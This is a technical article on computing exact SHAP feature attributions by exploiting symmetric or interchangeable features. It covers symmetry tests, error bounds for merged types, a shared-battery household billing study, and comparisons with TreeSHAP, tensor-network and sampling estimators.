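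For whole-number values and a threshold q, two features with values a < b are symmetric players exactly when no set of the other features has a total from q − b to q − a − 1. With the threshold at 60, the 30 and the 40 would differ only if the remaining features could total 20 to 29. The only other feature is 50, so the two are symmetric. With many features, this check includes the subset-sum problem, so finding hidden types is NP-hard even though computing any one coalition's value takes only one addition per feature.

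Shrot and colleagues had in mind systems in which the number of agents grows while the number of kinds stays small. The designer of such a system often already knows the kinds. For SHAP, too, it is usually best to use the types that are already apparent rather than search for more, since missing a symmetry slows the computation but doesn't make the result less accurate.

### Testing a black box

If we can only run the model, proving that even one pair of features is interchangeable takes exponentially many comparisons. Suppose a model has n yes/no features and we want to know whether swapping features i and j ever changes the output. Swapping them changes the input only when their values differ, so for each of the 2^(n−2) settings of the other features, we must compare the output for (1, 0) with the output for (0, 1).

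No method can skip a comparison. Suppose a method certifies a symmetric model without running it on one of these inputs. Changing the model's output at that input would break the symmetry, but the method would get the same outputs and wrongly issue the same certificate. With 20 features, certifying one pair takes 262,144 comparisons of two runs each, or nearly nine minutes at a millisecond per run. Enumerating all the coalitions for a baseline explanation takes only twice as long and gives every SHAP value, so certifying symmetry this way to save time on SHAP is pointless.

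Random tests take much less computation but give weaker guarantees. If a fraction ε of the possible comparisons are violations, then t independent random tests all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^t, which is at most e^(−εt). This upper bound is 5 percent when εt = ln 20 ≈ 3, so t tests without a violation give 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/t. For example, 3,000 tests without a violation put it below 0.1 percent. If 99 features are each checked against the same representative with t tests, the bound on each violation rate must rise to about 7.6/t to have 95 percent confidence in all 99 bounds together.

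The rate depends on how we choose the tests. Suppose a model with 100 features outputs 1 if every feature except feature 2 equals 1, and we explain an input of all ones with a reference of all zeros. Feature 2 has no effect, so it is not interchangeable with feature 1. But replacing one with the other changes a coalition's value only if the coalition contains all 98 other features. If we choose whether to include each of those 98 features by a coin flip, we will essentially never test that case.

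It is better to choose the size of the coalition first, with each size from 0 to 98 equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. The coalition of all 98 others then comes up once in 99 tests on average, and 296 tests find the violation with 95 percent probability. This choice also matches the Shapley value. Subtracting the formula for φ_j from the one for φ_i gives

φ_i − φ_j = average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}),

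where S is drawn in just this way from the other players. In the example, the difference is 1/99, the same as the violation rate.

### Testing the data

Using symmetry to compute exact SHAP values requires a dataset's columns to be exchangeable. For most tables, this is a much stronger assumption than the common one that the rows are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

With a single reference input z, the data condition holds if z_i = z_j. With a list of background records, we can swap columns i and j, sort the rows of the original and swapped lists, and check whether the two lists are identical. Raw samples almost never pass this check, so we need to assess whether the population they were drawn from is symmetric, which would justify smoothing the sample over all reorderings of the features.

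A simple test can often rule out exchangeability. If two binary features are exchangeable, each should equal 1 in about half of the records where they differ. If one feature equals 1 in 65 out of 100 such records, it is three standard errors from an even split. Exchangeable features must also have the same variance, and every pair must have the same correlation.

Testing whether n features are exchangeable requires checking only two reorderings of the columns, not all n!. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2021), in *Application of the Cramér–Wold theorem to testing for invariance under group actions*, use the swap of the first two columns and the cycle that moves every column along by one place. Repeating and combining these two operations can produce any ordering, so a distribution that is unchanged by both is exchangeable.

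For each operation, Fraiman and colleagues split the records into two halves and apply the operation to one half. They then compute a weighted sum of each record's columns, using random weights, and compare the two sets of sums with the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Given enough data, the procedure detects any departure from exchangeability. The proof requires continuous data whose extreme values are not too frequent, so it doesn't cover yes/no features or ratings. They also give a version that uses several random weightings to detect departures more reliably.

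Other tests also compare the data with a transformed copy. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) describes tests that need only a way to measure the distance between distributions and a way to draw random transformations. *Copula Entropy* (2025) proposes a version based on an entropy measure and notes that it extends to exchangeability.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) tests for symmetry by training a classifier to tell original records from randomly transformed ones. If the data are symmetric, no classifier can beat 50 percent accuracy on new records. Applied to rotations of molecules and 3D objects, the test showed several standard datasets to be far from symmetric, and it also works for reordered columns. Accuracy only slightly above 50 percent can still mean a large asymmetry. Suppose two yes/no features take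 the values (1, 0) in 30 percent of records and (0, 1) in 10 percent, and agree in the rest. The first feature then equals 1 in 20 percentage points more of the records than the second, but even the best classifier is right only 55 percent of the time.

Passing any of these tests is weaker evidence for exchangeability than failing one is against it. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in data over time, shows that no test can certify exchangeability from a single sequence. The sequence could have come from a process that randomly shuffles a fixed set of values, which is exchangeable, or from one that always outputs that exact sequence, which is not exchangeable unless all the values are equal. Many independent records help limit how large an asymmetry can be, but tests can still miss small ones. For example, with 400 records, two independent yes/no features with frequencies of 50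 and 55 percent will usually pass a test for equal frequencies.

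## Can nearly interchangeable features be treated as identical?

Yes, but the result is an approximation, and the general guarantee on its error weakens as the number of features grows. The method sorts similar players into a few types, gives all players of a type the same value, and applies the type-counting formula. This produces the exact Shapley values of the simplified game, which only approximate those of the original. Game theory already uses approximate types. *Approximate cores of games and economies with clubs* classifies games by how many approximate types of player they have and how good the approximation is, although it studies which divisions of the proceeds are stable, not the Shapley value.

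In the earlier voting game, the input (4, 3, 2, 1) with a threshold of 6 has SHAP values of 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. If we merge the 4 with the 3 and the 2 with the 1, replacing each pair with its average, the input becomes (3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5) and the SHAP values become 4/12, 4/12, 2/12 and 2/12. This merge also separates the 3 and the 2, which are symmetric players in the original game, so closeness in value does not reliably show which features play similar roles.

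### How far the attributions can move

Suppose simplifying the game changes each coalition's value by at most ε. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so it changes by at most 2ε. The Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, so it also changes by at most 2ε.

This limit is the best possible for a single player. If the value of every coalition containing player i rises by ε and the value of every other coalition falls by ε, player i's share rises by exactly 2ε. The players' shares can't all rise this much at once, because by efficiency the changes in the shares sum to the change in v(N) − v(∅), which is at most 2ε.

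Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove the equivalent result that the absolute values of each feature's weights on the coalition values add up to 2. This holds for every linear attribution rule that keeps a feature's score between its smallest and largest marginal contributions.

Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2020), in *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions*, instead bound the sum of the squared errors of the n Shapley values by 2/n times the sum of the squared errors of all 2^n coalition values. This bound is useful if only a few coalition values are wrong, but not if 2^100 of them are each slightly off. They also show that errors with no particular direction mostly cancel. We can't count on that here, because rounding one feature up in an increasing model raises the value of every coalition that contains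 it.

The 2ε bound also applies to models that are only nearly symmetric. Lin and colleagues show that if two models' outputs differ by at most ε on every input, their coalition values in baseline and interventional SHAP also differ by at most ε. We can therefore approximate the original model's SHAP values with those of a symmetric model whose outputs are within ε of it. In conditional SHAP, the two models only need to be this close on inputs that can occur in the data.

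For nearly exchangeable data, a similar bound follows from the definition of interventional SHAP. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, moving a fraction τ of the probability from some inputs to others changes each coalition value by at most τ. Each attribution is an average of differences between two coalition values, so it changes by at most 2τ. Suppose two yes/no features take the values (1, 0) in 30 percent of records and (0, 1) in 10 percent. Changing both shares to 20 percent moves 10 percent of the probability, so no attribution changes by more than 0.2.

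### Rounding values to a grid

Suppose the model is fully symmetric, its features lie between 0 and 1, and changing one feature changes the output by at most L per unit. If we divide the range into b bins of width δ = 1/b and round each value in x to the midpoint of its bin, the resulting baseline SHAP game has at most b types when every feature has the same reference value.

Rounding moves each feature value by at most δ/2. A coalition contains at most n features, so the coalition's value changes by at most ε = Lnδ/2, and the error in each attribution is at most 2ε = Lnδ. A closer count halves this bound, because a coalition contains only about half the features on average. If the reference values differ, we can round them too, but the bound is then Lnδ again and there can be up to b² types, one for each pair of input and reference bins.

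In interventional SHAP, the same bound holds when the features are exchangeable. In conditional SHAP, rounding a known value also changes the distribution of the unknown ones, so Lin and colleagues replace L with L + 2BM. Here B is the largest possible size of the output, and M limits how fast that distribution changes with the known values. Their L applies to straight-line distance, so the error bound becomes (L + 2BM) × √n × δ. M is zero for independent features but can be very large if one feature is almost determined by the others.

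To guarantee an error of at most α in baseline SHAP, the simple bound requires b = Ln/α bins, which grows in proportion to n if L is fixed. With L = 1, α = 0.1 and 100 features, that is 1,000 bins, so most features may end up alone in a bin. If there are fewer bins than features and the values spread evenly over them, each bin holds α/L features, which gives (1 + α/L)^(Ln/α) profiles. This number grows exponentially in n for any fixed L and α.

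The outlook seems better if L = 1/n, as it is for a function of the features' mean with slope at most 1. The factors of n cancel, so the bound becomes δ and 1/α bins are enough for any number of features. The running time is then polynomial for any fixed accuracy, but the exponent grows with the number of bins. For 100 features, an error of 0.2 requires five bins and at most 4.1 million profiles, while an error of 0.1 requires ten bins and up to 26 billion.

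These guarantees can allow errors larger than any SHAP value. A single feature can change the output by at most L, so no SHAP value is larger than L. With 100 features and L = 1/n, that limit is 0.01, but the guarantees allow an error of up to 0.1. Even the sharper bound, Lnδ/2, is below L only when there are more than n/2 bins.

Smoothness gives a more useful guarantee for functions of the mean. Let the model be ρ(mean), where the slope of ρ is at most 1 and changes by at most C per unit. Feature i moves the mean by at most 1/n when it joins a coalition. Rounding the other features changes the slope it encounters by at most Cδ/2, and rounding feature i itself changes its contribution by at most δ/(2n). The error is therefore at most

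(1 + C) × δ/(2n).

Like the SHAP values, this error bound shrinks as n grows. With C = 1, five bins keep the error below 20 percent of the largest possible SHAP value, and ten bins keep it below 10 percent, for any number of features. If the function depends only on the mean, the table of sums for small whole numbers takes even less computation, because a finer grid enlarges the table without raising the exponent.

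The value chosen for each bin also matters. Suppose the model squares the mean of four features, the input is (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7) and the reference is 0.

| Values used | SHAP values | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.060, 0.070 | 0.16 |
| Bin midpoints: 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.031, 0.031, 0.094, 0.094 | 0.25 |
| Bin averages: 0.15, 0.15, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.015, 0.015, 0.065, 0.065 | 0.16 |

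The averages preserve the total, so they also preserve the prediction.

### Why the error grows with the number of features

Suppose that replacing one member of a type with another never changes a coalition's value by more than η. The Shapley values of any two members i and j then differ by at most η, because φ_i − φ_j is an average of such changes. Giving every member the type's average Shapley value would therefore cause an error of at most η per member, regardless of n.

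We can treat nearly interchangeable players as identical by replacing v(S) with w(s), the average of v over all coalitions with the same profile s as S. The new game is the average of all the games we get by relabelling players within their types, so by linearity each player's Shapley value is the average of the original Shapley values for their type. But each w(s) can be an average over exponentially many coalitions, so we may have to estimate it by sampling instead of computing it exactly.

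Scoring one representative coalition per profile avoids those averages, but two coalitions with the same profile can be up to n/2 swaps apart. If each swap changes the value by η in the same direction, the representative's value can be off by nη/2. The factor of n therefore comes from using one coalition to represent many, while assigning equal shares adds little error.

### Two hundred households

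The most detailed application of merged types is to electricity bills. *Efficient Methods for Approximating the Shapley Value for Asset Sharing* (Cremers, Robu and colleagues, 2023) considers households that share a wind turbine and a battery. The players are the households, and a coalition's value is what its members would pay for a year's electricity. Computing this value for one coalition requires simulating the battery over a year in 17,520 half-hour steps.

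A transformer in Europe typically serves 50 to 200 households. In the earlier energy studies that Cremers and colleagues reviewed, exact calculations usually covered fewer than ten players. Cremers and colleagues reached 200 by sorting households into a few demand patterns, giving each household its group's average demand, and then using type counting, which they present as a new algorithm.

For the communities with two patterns, they took 200 households from a trial in the Thames Valley and separated the largest consumers from the rest. For those with four, they clustered 5,251 London households by electricity use on winter weekdays. They chose four of the nine resulting clusters: an evening peak, steady use through the day, twin peaks in the morning and evening, and a rare "night owl" pattern with high demand overnight. In a shorter paper with the same title, Cremers, Robu and colleagues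 (2022) used three patterns.

The number of clusters was partly a matter of judgement. In *Efficient Shapley Value Approximation Methods for Cost Redistribution in Energy Communities*, a master's thesis on the same project, Cremers (2022) looked for the point where adding clusters stops helping much and found no clear one.

Their formula for the number of profiles gives these counts for 200 households:

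| Households of each pattern | Profiles to score |
|---|---|
| 180, 20 | 3,801 |
| 160, 40 | 6,601 |
| 140, 40, 20 | 121,401 |
| 140, 20, 20, 20 | 1,305,801 |
| 60, 60, 60, 20 | 4,766,601 |

Full enumeration would need 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. The studies give growth rates instead of measured running times. For N households with K patterns, the calculation grows as N^K × (K − 1) with merging and 2^N × (N − 1) without it. The last row is about 84 billion half-hour steps. Cremers ran the thesis experiments on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory, so the calculation doesn't need special hardware.

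The purpose of the exact values was to test three approximations. One charges each household what it adds to the bill of all the others, then rescales the charges to match the total. Another, which Cremers and colleagues call stratified expected values, replaces the other households with copies of their average and computes one contribution for each coalition size. The third samples 1,000 coalitions per household. The yearly bills for 180 small and 20 large consumers were:

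| Method | Small consumer | Large consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values of the simplified game | £245.30 | £674.88 |
| Contribution to all the others | £245.71 | £671.19 |
| Stratified expected values | £245.33 | £674.64 |
| Adaptive sampling | £245.50 | £674.47 |

In communities of more than 100 households, all three methods came within 1 percent of the exact values. In the smallest communities, the method based on the contribution to all the others was off by about 5 percent for the large consumer's bill, so testing it on a few households would have been misleading about its accuracy with 200. The night owls, a tenth of the community, were the hardest to approximate. Even with 200 households, the same method was off by 0.5 to 0.6 percent for their bills.

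These percentages compare approximations with the exact values of a community of averaged households, so they don't measure the error from merging. Nobody computed the Shapley values of the 200 real households. The average demand of 180 households is much smoother than any one household's demand, so a small coalition of averaged households may be cheaper to supply than a small coalition of real ones. A direct check was feasible, because enumerating the coalitions of 20 real households takes about a million simulations, fewer than the largest merged community needed.

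The large communities may also be an easy test. If a household's contribution to the other 199 nearly determines its share, the game is probably close to additive at that size.

### From households to features

The household game resembles a Deep Sets model because its value depends only on the sum of the members' demands and the number of members. Each member's demand is encoded as 17,520 numbers, which makes a table of possible sums impractical, but the computation needed for type counting depends on the number of clusters, not the encoding's length. The same approach could therefore work for sets of sentences or scanned points, if a few clusters describe them well enough.

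That condition is hard to meet. Splitting a 1,000-point cloud into three equal clusters already gives about 37 million profiles, and five clusters give about 330 billion. But with only three clusters, the model has to recognize a chair from three distinct positions, and its output may have little to do with the original prediction.

Merging usually fails at an earlier step for the columns of an ordinary table, because a model doesn't treat columns such as age and income alike, and rounding their values can't change that. Households avoid this problem because they all enter the bill in the same way.

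Errors also matter more in explanations than in bills. The bills in these communities are all hundreds of pounds, so an error of 1 percent is small for everyone, but SHAP values can be close to zero or have opposite signs. If a model adds up its inputs and the reference is 0.5, features with values of 0.45 and 0.55 have SHAP values of −0.05 and 0.05, but merging them at 0.5 gives both a SHAP value of zero.

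### Merging into types or grouping into one player

Another way to reduce the work is to treat each group of features as a single player. *groupShapley* (2021) applies the Shapley value to groups and gives each one a single score. With 50 features in five groups of ten, there are 2^5 = 32 coalitions rather than 2^50. Treating the features within each group as identical instead keeps all 50 players and leaves 11^5 = 161,051 profiles.

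Grouping takes less computation because it scores the group as a single player, and that score is generally not the sum of the members' individual scores. In the lender's model with one salary and 99 interchangeable guarantors, the salary receives 99/100 and the guarantors share the remaining 1/100. If the guarantors are grouped, approval requires both the salary and the group, so each receives 1/2. Individual guarantors score close to zero because any one of them can replace another, but the group scores much higher because approval requires at least one guarantor.

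The difference matters if someone later divides the group's score among its members. An equal split would give each guarantor 1/198, which is 50 times the individual Shapley value of 1/9,900. *Valuating User Data in a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2019) computes one Shapley value for each cluster of users with similar film ratings, to estimate what their data are worth to a recommendation system.

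Grouping can combine dissimilar features, such as a street, a town and a postcode, into one player called "address". It suits questions about the group as a whole, such as how much an applicant's address affected the decision. To find out how much the postcode contributed on its own, we have to keep it as a separate player.

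## How does symmetry compare with other ways to compute SHAP at scale?

Most exact SHAP computation in practice relies on model structure other than symmetry. It can be tractable even when all the features are different, if the model adds up simple pieces, has interactions among only a few features at a time, or processes the features in sequence with a small memory. Symmetry instead helps with models in which any number of features can interact but there are only a few kinds of feature.

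### Linear models and trees

In a linear regression, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so one pass over the features is enough to compute them all. Marzouk and colleagues note that LinearSHAP, the SHAP library's method for these models, assumes independent features. Interventional SHAP doesn't need that assumption, because the average of a weighted sum depends only on each feature's average.

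For decision trees, the standard method is TreeSHAP. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as O(TLD²) for T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. With 100 trees of 64 leaves and depth 6, each explanation takes about 230,000 basic steps, whether the table has 20 columns or 2,000.

TreeSHAP comes in two versions. One averages over a background dataset and gives exact interventional SHAP values. The other, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background data. When a tree tests an unknown feature, this version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) says this version is the most widely used because it is fast, but notes that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

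Path-dependent TreeSHAP can even give symmetric features different values. One example uses the six records on which the early TreeSHAP got a conditional average wrong, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) twice each and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once each. The model outputs 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the features meet all three conditions for symmetric players, and both interventional and conditional SHAP give them 1/3 each. Half the records have a 1 for feature 1, and two thirds of those have a 1 for feature 2, so the path-dependent values for a tree that tests feature 1 first are v(∅) = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, v({1}) = 2/3, v({2}) = 1/2 and v({1, 2}) = 1. These give SHAP values of 5/12 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. A tree that tests feature 2 first computes the same function, but the two SHAP values are swapped.

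The background version avoids this problem but takes longer, since a direct implementation compares every explained input with every background row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) credits Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci with a method that processes the trees and the background in advance, so that the time grows with the sum of the number of inputs and the number of background rows instead of their product. With 10,000 of each, the sum is 20,000 and the product is 100 million.

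### Interactions among a few features

A boosted ensemble can have thousands of depth-4 trees, but none of its interactions involves more than four features. In *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, Hu and Wang (2023) call the size of the largest interaction the order of the model. They use it to compute exact SHAP values from only very small and very large coalitions.

The SHAP value φ_i is the unweighted average of D_0, D_1, …, D_(n−1), where D_k is the average amount that feature i adds to a coalition of size k.

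1. Write the game as a weighted sum of the simple games u_T, where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of T. Feature i adds 1 to such a game only if the other r members of T are already present. For a random coalition of size k, the chance of that is k(k − 1)…(k − r + 1) divided by (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − r), which is a polynomial in k of degree r.
2. In a model of order K, no set T with a nonzero weight has more than K members. So D_k is a polynomial in k of degree at most K − 1.
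3. A few values determine a polynomial of low degree, and therefore its average. The cheapest values to compute are at the smallest and largest sizes, where there are few coalitions.

For order 3 or 4, solving Hu and Wang's equations for the weights gives

φ_i = (7 − n)/12 × (D_0 + D_(n−1)) + (n − 1)/12 × (D_1 + D_(n−2)).

Hu and Wang prove their general formula by induction; the polynomial argument above is a shorter derivation from the definitions.

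We can check the formula on a model with 100 features that outputs the product of the first three. All features are 1 in the input and 0 in the reference, so the first three should each receive 1/3. Feature 1 adds nothing to coalitions of size 0 or 1, so D_0 = D_1 = 0. It adds 1 when all other features are present, so D_99 = 1. Coalitions of size 98 leave out one other feature, and feature 1 adds 1 unless that feature is 2 or 3. This is true of 97 of the 99 coalitions, so D_98 = 97/99. The formula gives −7.75 × 1 + 8.25 × 97/99 = 1/3, without using any coalition of size 3 to 97.

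The number of model runs needed for all 100 baseline SHAP values grows quickly with the order. As before, a run takes a millisecond.

| Order of the model | Runs for 100 features | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 202 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 or 4 | 10,102 | 10 seconds |
| 5 or 6 | 333,502 | 6 minutes |
| 7 or 8 | 8.2 million | 2.3 hours |

Hu and Wang timed 10,000 explanations of models with 20 features. At order 2, their formula took 0.08 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds for sampling 100 orderings. At order 6, both methods took between 5 and 6 seconds, but only the formula was exact.

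If the order is unknown, they suggest raising it in steps until the SHAP values stop changing. This rule is sensible for most models, but it can fail badly. Suppose a model with 100 yes/no features outputs 1 if feature 1 and exactly 49 others are 1, with the same input and reference as before. Feature 1 changes the output only when it joins a set of exactly 49 other features, so its estimate is 0 at every order we could feasibly compute, while its SHAP value is 1/100. Type counting handles this model easily, because the other 99 features are interchangeable and there are only 200 profiles. The order-2 formula works better for a model with 100 different weights and a few pairwise interactions. Such a model can have 100 types, too many for type counting, but the formula needs just 202 runs.

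The formula's weights are around 8 in magnitude for 100 features and keep growing with n, so they magnify the effect of any weak interaction above the assumed order. The method also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, where a feature that the model ignores can still change a coalition's value.

### Models that read features in sequence

Weighted automata read the features one at a time and can represent feature interactions of any order. To compute their SHAP values, Marzouk and colleagues write a coalition as a string with blanks for the unknown features. They build small automata that assign each string its Shapley weight and fill the blanks from the data distribution, then combine these with the model into one larger automaton. Multiplying one matrix per feature sums the larger automaton's output over all 2^n strings without listing them.

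This method gives polynomial-time algorithms for baseline and interventional SHAP on data from hidden Markov models, which include lists of records as a special case. Trees and linear regressions can be converted to automata, so the method extends TreeSHAP and LinearSHAP to data with more complicated dependence between features. It can also compute a feature's average SHAP value over the whole distribution.

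*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) generalizes this to tensor networks, which store a large multi-dimensional array as many small arrays linked together. Computing interventional SHAP is #P-hard for tensor networks in general, but takes polynomial time if the arrays form a chain, called a tensor train. With enough parallel processors, the time for tensor trains grows only with the square of log n. Decision trees, sums of trees and linear models can be converted to tensor trains, so the same parallel method works for them.

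Computing SHAP for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Narrow layers make it easier, because converting the network to a tensor train takes R^W steps times a polynomial, where W is the largest number of neurons in a layer and R is the largest number of agreeing inputs that any neuron needs to switch on. With R = 5, R^W is about 10 million for 10 neurons per layer and 8 × 10^69 for 100.

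For baseline SHAP, width matters because the table of sums from the threshold models grows quickly with the number of neurons in the first layer. Each of these neurons adds up terms of +1 and −1 and compares the total with a threshold, so a coalition affects the output only through one small whole number per neuron. The table needs one dimension for each of these numbers and one for coalition size. With 100 features, it has about a million entries for two neurons, 100 million for three and 10^12 for five. The later layers can have any depth or width, because we run them on each entry.

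### Scores and decisions

A generalized additive model adds up a separate function of each feature, so the effect of age can rise and then fall but can't depend on income. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that the difficulty of computing SHAP for these models depends heavily on whether the output is a number or a class. They assume independent features throughout.

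If the output is a number, a feature's SHAP value is the output of that feature's function minus the function's average. The average is easy to compute if the feature has few possible values or if the function is a spline, a curve made of low-degree polynomials. If the functions are neural networks or boosted trees and the features have a very wide range of values, computing even one average can be #P-hard.

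If the model instead outputs yes when the sum reaches a threshold, computing SHAP values is #P-complete for all these types of function. A table of sums makes the computation tractable again when each feature has few possible values and the coefficients are small whole numbers. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest grouping feature values into bins and rounding coefficients. The SHAP values are then exact for the rounded model, whose output can differ from the original's near the threshold.

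Another way to avoid the problem is to explain the score instead of the decision. For the voting game with votes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, the SHAP values of the score are 4, 3, 2 and 1. But the SHAP values of the decision are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12, so explaining the score may mislead someone who wants to know why an application failed.

Ensembles of trees show the same divide between averaging and voting. Marzouk and colleagues prove that voting makes baseline SHAP hard by turning a logical formula with m clauses into 2m − 1 trees. Each of m trees votes yes if its clause is true and an extra feature is 1, and the other m − 1 always vote no, so a yes majority requires every clause to be true. When the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, the extra feature's SHAP value is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. Even deciding whether a SHAP value is zero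 is therefore NP-hard.

SHAP values are also hard to compute for neural networks, even those with a single sigmoid neuron. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes an exact method for neural networks that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each SHAP value and narrows them until they meet. The bounds meet immediately on a linear model, but in the worst case the method takes time exponential in the number of features.

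### Where symmetry still helps

These hardness proofs rely on features that play different roles, either because the model weights them differently or because their values differ. A network that applies the same weights to every feature, on yes/no inputs, has neither problem. Suppose such a network outputs the majority of 101 features. Its interactions involve up to 101 features, so the order-based formula doesn't help. A decision tree can't determine the majority until 51 of the features it has tested have the same value, so an equivalent tree would need at least 2^51 leaves. But running the network 102 times, once for each possible number of ones, provides all the outputs that type counting needs.

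We can use symmetry to compute exact SHAP values without looking inside the network, as long as its design guarantees symmetry. This also works for networks that share weights only within blocks, such as groups of similar questions. Symmetry also has an advantage when features depend on each other, because conditional SHAP stays tractable if the data are exchangeable, while most other methods cover it only for independent features.

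| Structure | SHAP version | Cost of exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Baseline, interventional | One pass over the features |
| Sum of trees | Baseline, interventional | Polynomial in the size of the trees and background |
| Interactions of at most K features (K even) | Baseline, interventional | About n^(K/2) coalition values |
| Weighted automaton, data from a hidden Markov model | Baseline, interventional | Polynomial |
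| Tensor train | Interventional | Polynomial, and fast in parallel |
| Binarized network of width W | Interventional | R^W times a polynomial |
| Additive regression, independent features | Interventional and conditional | One average per feature, if the averages are easy |
| Symmetric model, exchangeable features with k values | All three | O(n^(2k−1)) |

The list isn't complete. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) mentions further exact methods for Gaussian processes, product kernels and graph neural networks.

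### What random sampling costs

Sampling needs none of these structures. Each random ordering gives one marginal contribution of feature i, and the average over many orderings estimates φ_i. If every contribution lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent random numbers, limits the chance that the average of t contributions is off by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2tε²/2²) = 2 exp(−tε²/2).

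The 2² is the square of the range's width. For an error below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires

t = 2 ln(40)/0.01² ≈ 74,000 orderings.

Each ordering takes two runs of the model, so at a millisecond per run, one baseline SHAP value takes about two and a half minutes, whether the model has 20 features or 20,000.

To estimate all the SHAP values, we can add the features one at a time, so that each ordering gives a contribution for every feature from n + 1 runs. For 95 percent confidence in 100 estimates at once, the 40 in the formula becomes 4,000, and t rises to about 166,000 orderings. These require 16.8 million runs, which take 4.7 hours. Methods that use every run for every feature need fewer runs. For a version of KernelSHAP, a bound in *Adalina* (2026) guarantees a typical error of 0.01 per feature with between one and two million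 runs when coalition values lie between −1 and 1.

### The best current estimators

These guarantees hold for any model, but SHAP values for real models are usually much easier to estimate. The most accurate recent estimators sample some coalitions, fit a simpler model to those coalitions' values, and compute the simpler model's Shapley values exactly. KernelSHAP already does this with a linear fit. According to *Shapley Values*, KernelSHAP's estimate is exact for an additive game once the sample is large enough to determine the fit.

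Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit boosted trees instead. They then sample the difference between the trees and the real game to correct the answer. Across eight datasets, with 40 coalition values per feature, the estimators had these average errors:

| Estimator | Relative squared error | Error as a share of the SHAP values' overall size |
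|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Boosted trees with correction | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. For 100 features, 40 values per feature means 4,000 runs, which take four seconds plus the time to fit the trees. A simpler version that fits the trees once instead of ten times is 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large.

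*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) introduces OddSHAP, which saves effort by ignoring the half of the game that cancels out of Shapley values. In the Shapley formula, a coalition and its complement have weights of the same size and opposite sign, so only the difference between their values matters. OddSHAP uses boosted trees to find the most important interactions and then fits only the part of the game that doesn't cancel.

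With about 100 coalition values per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank among 11 estimators on eight tasks. It had the lowest error on all four tasks with 60 or more features, but on none of the tasks with fewer. On a crime dataset with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the tree method of Witter and colleagues and 2.7 for random orderings.

The same cancellation explains why sampling coalitions together with their complements works so well. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with this paired sampling gives the same answer as a fit that includes all pairwise interactions, without needing to fit those interactions. Including higher-order interactions takes much more computation. With 100 features, a fit with all interactions of up to three features has 166,750 terms and needs more samples than that.

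Some of the exact algorithms are therefore also components of the best approximate ones. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends an exact tree algorithm to interactions and uses it on problems with thousands of features. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses a tensor network as the simpler model. In all these methods, the exact step is applied to the fitted model, so the result is still an estimate for the original model.

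### When exact values matter

An error of 1 percent is usually harmless in a bar chart of the most important features. The choice of SHAP version can matter far more, as it did for the salary in the lender's example.

Ties and small differences are harder to detect by sampling. If two features have SHAP values of 0.030 and 0.028, telling them apart takes an error below 0.001 for each, which requires 7.4 million orderings under the Hoeffding bound. If the values are exactly equal, no finite sample can establish that, and their ranking depends on random error. An exact method that uses types gives them the same value automatically.

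Sampling error can matter in an audit because it can change how features rank by SHAP value. Hu and Wang, who work at the bank Wells Fargo, point out that lenders must give reasons for declining an application. If a lender uses the features with the most negative SHAP values as its reasons, a second run with different random feature orderings could give the same applicant different reasons. Fixing the random seed makes the reasons reproducible but doesn't make them correct. An auditor may also want to know whether a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero, which sampling can't confirm. Even an exact zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

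Benchmarks of SHAP estimators also need exact values. Witter and colleagues enumerated all the coalitions of a neural network when there were fewer than 30 features. When there were more, they switched to random forests, whose exact values they could compute with a tree algorithm. Estimators that fit trees may do unusually well on such forests, so their reported advantage could be smaller for large neural networks. Symmetric networks also have exact values available at that size, and testing on them wouldn't favour trees.
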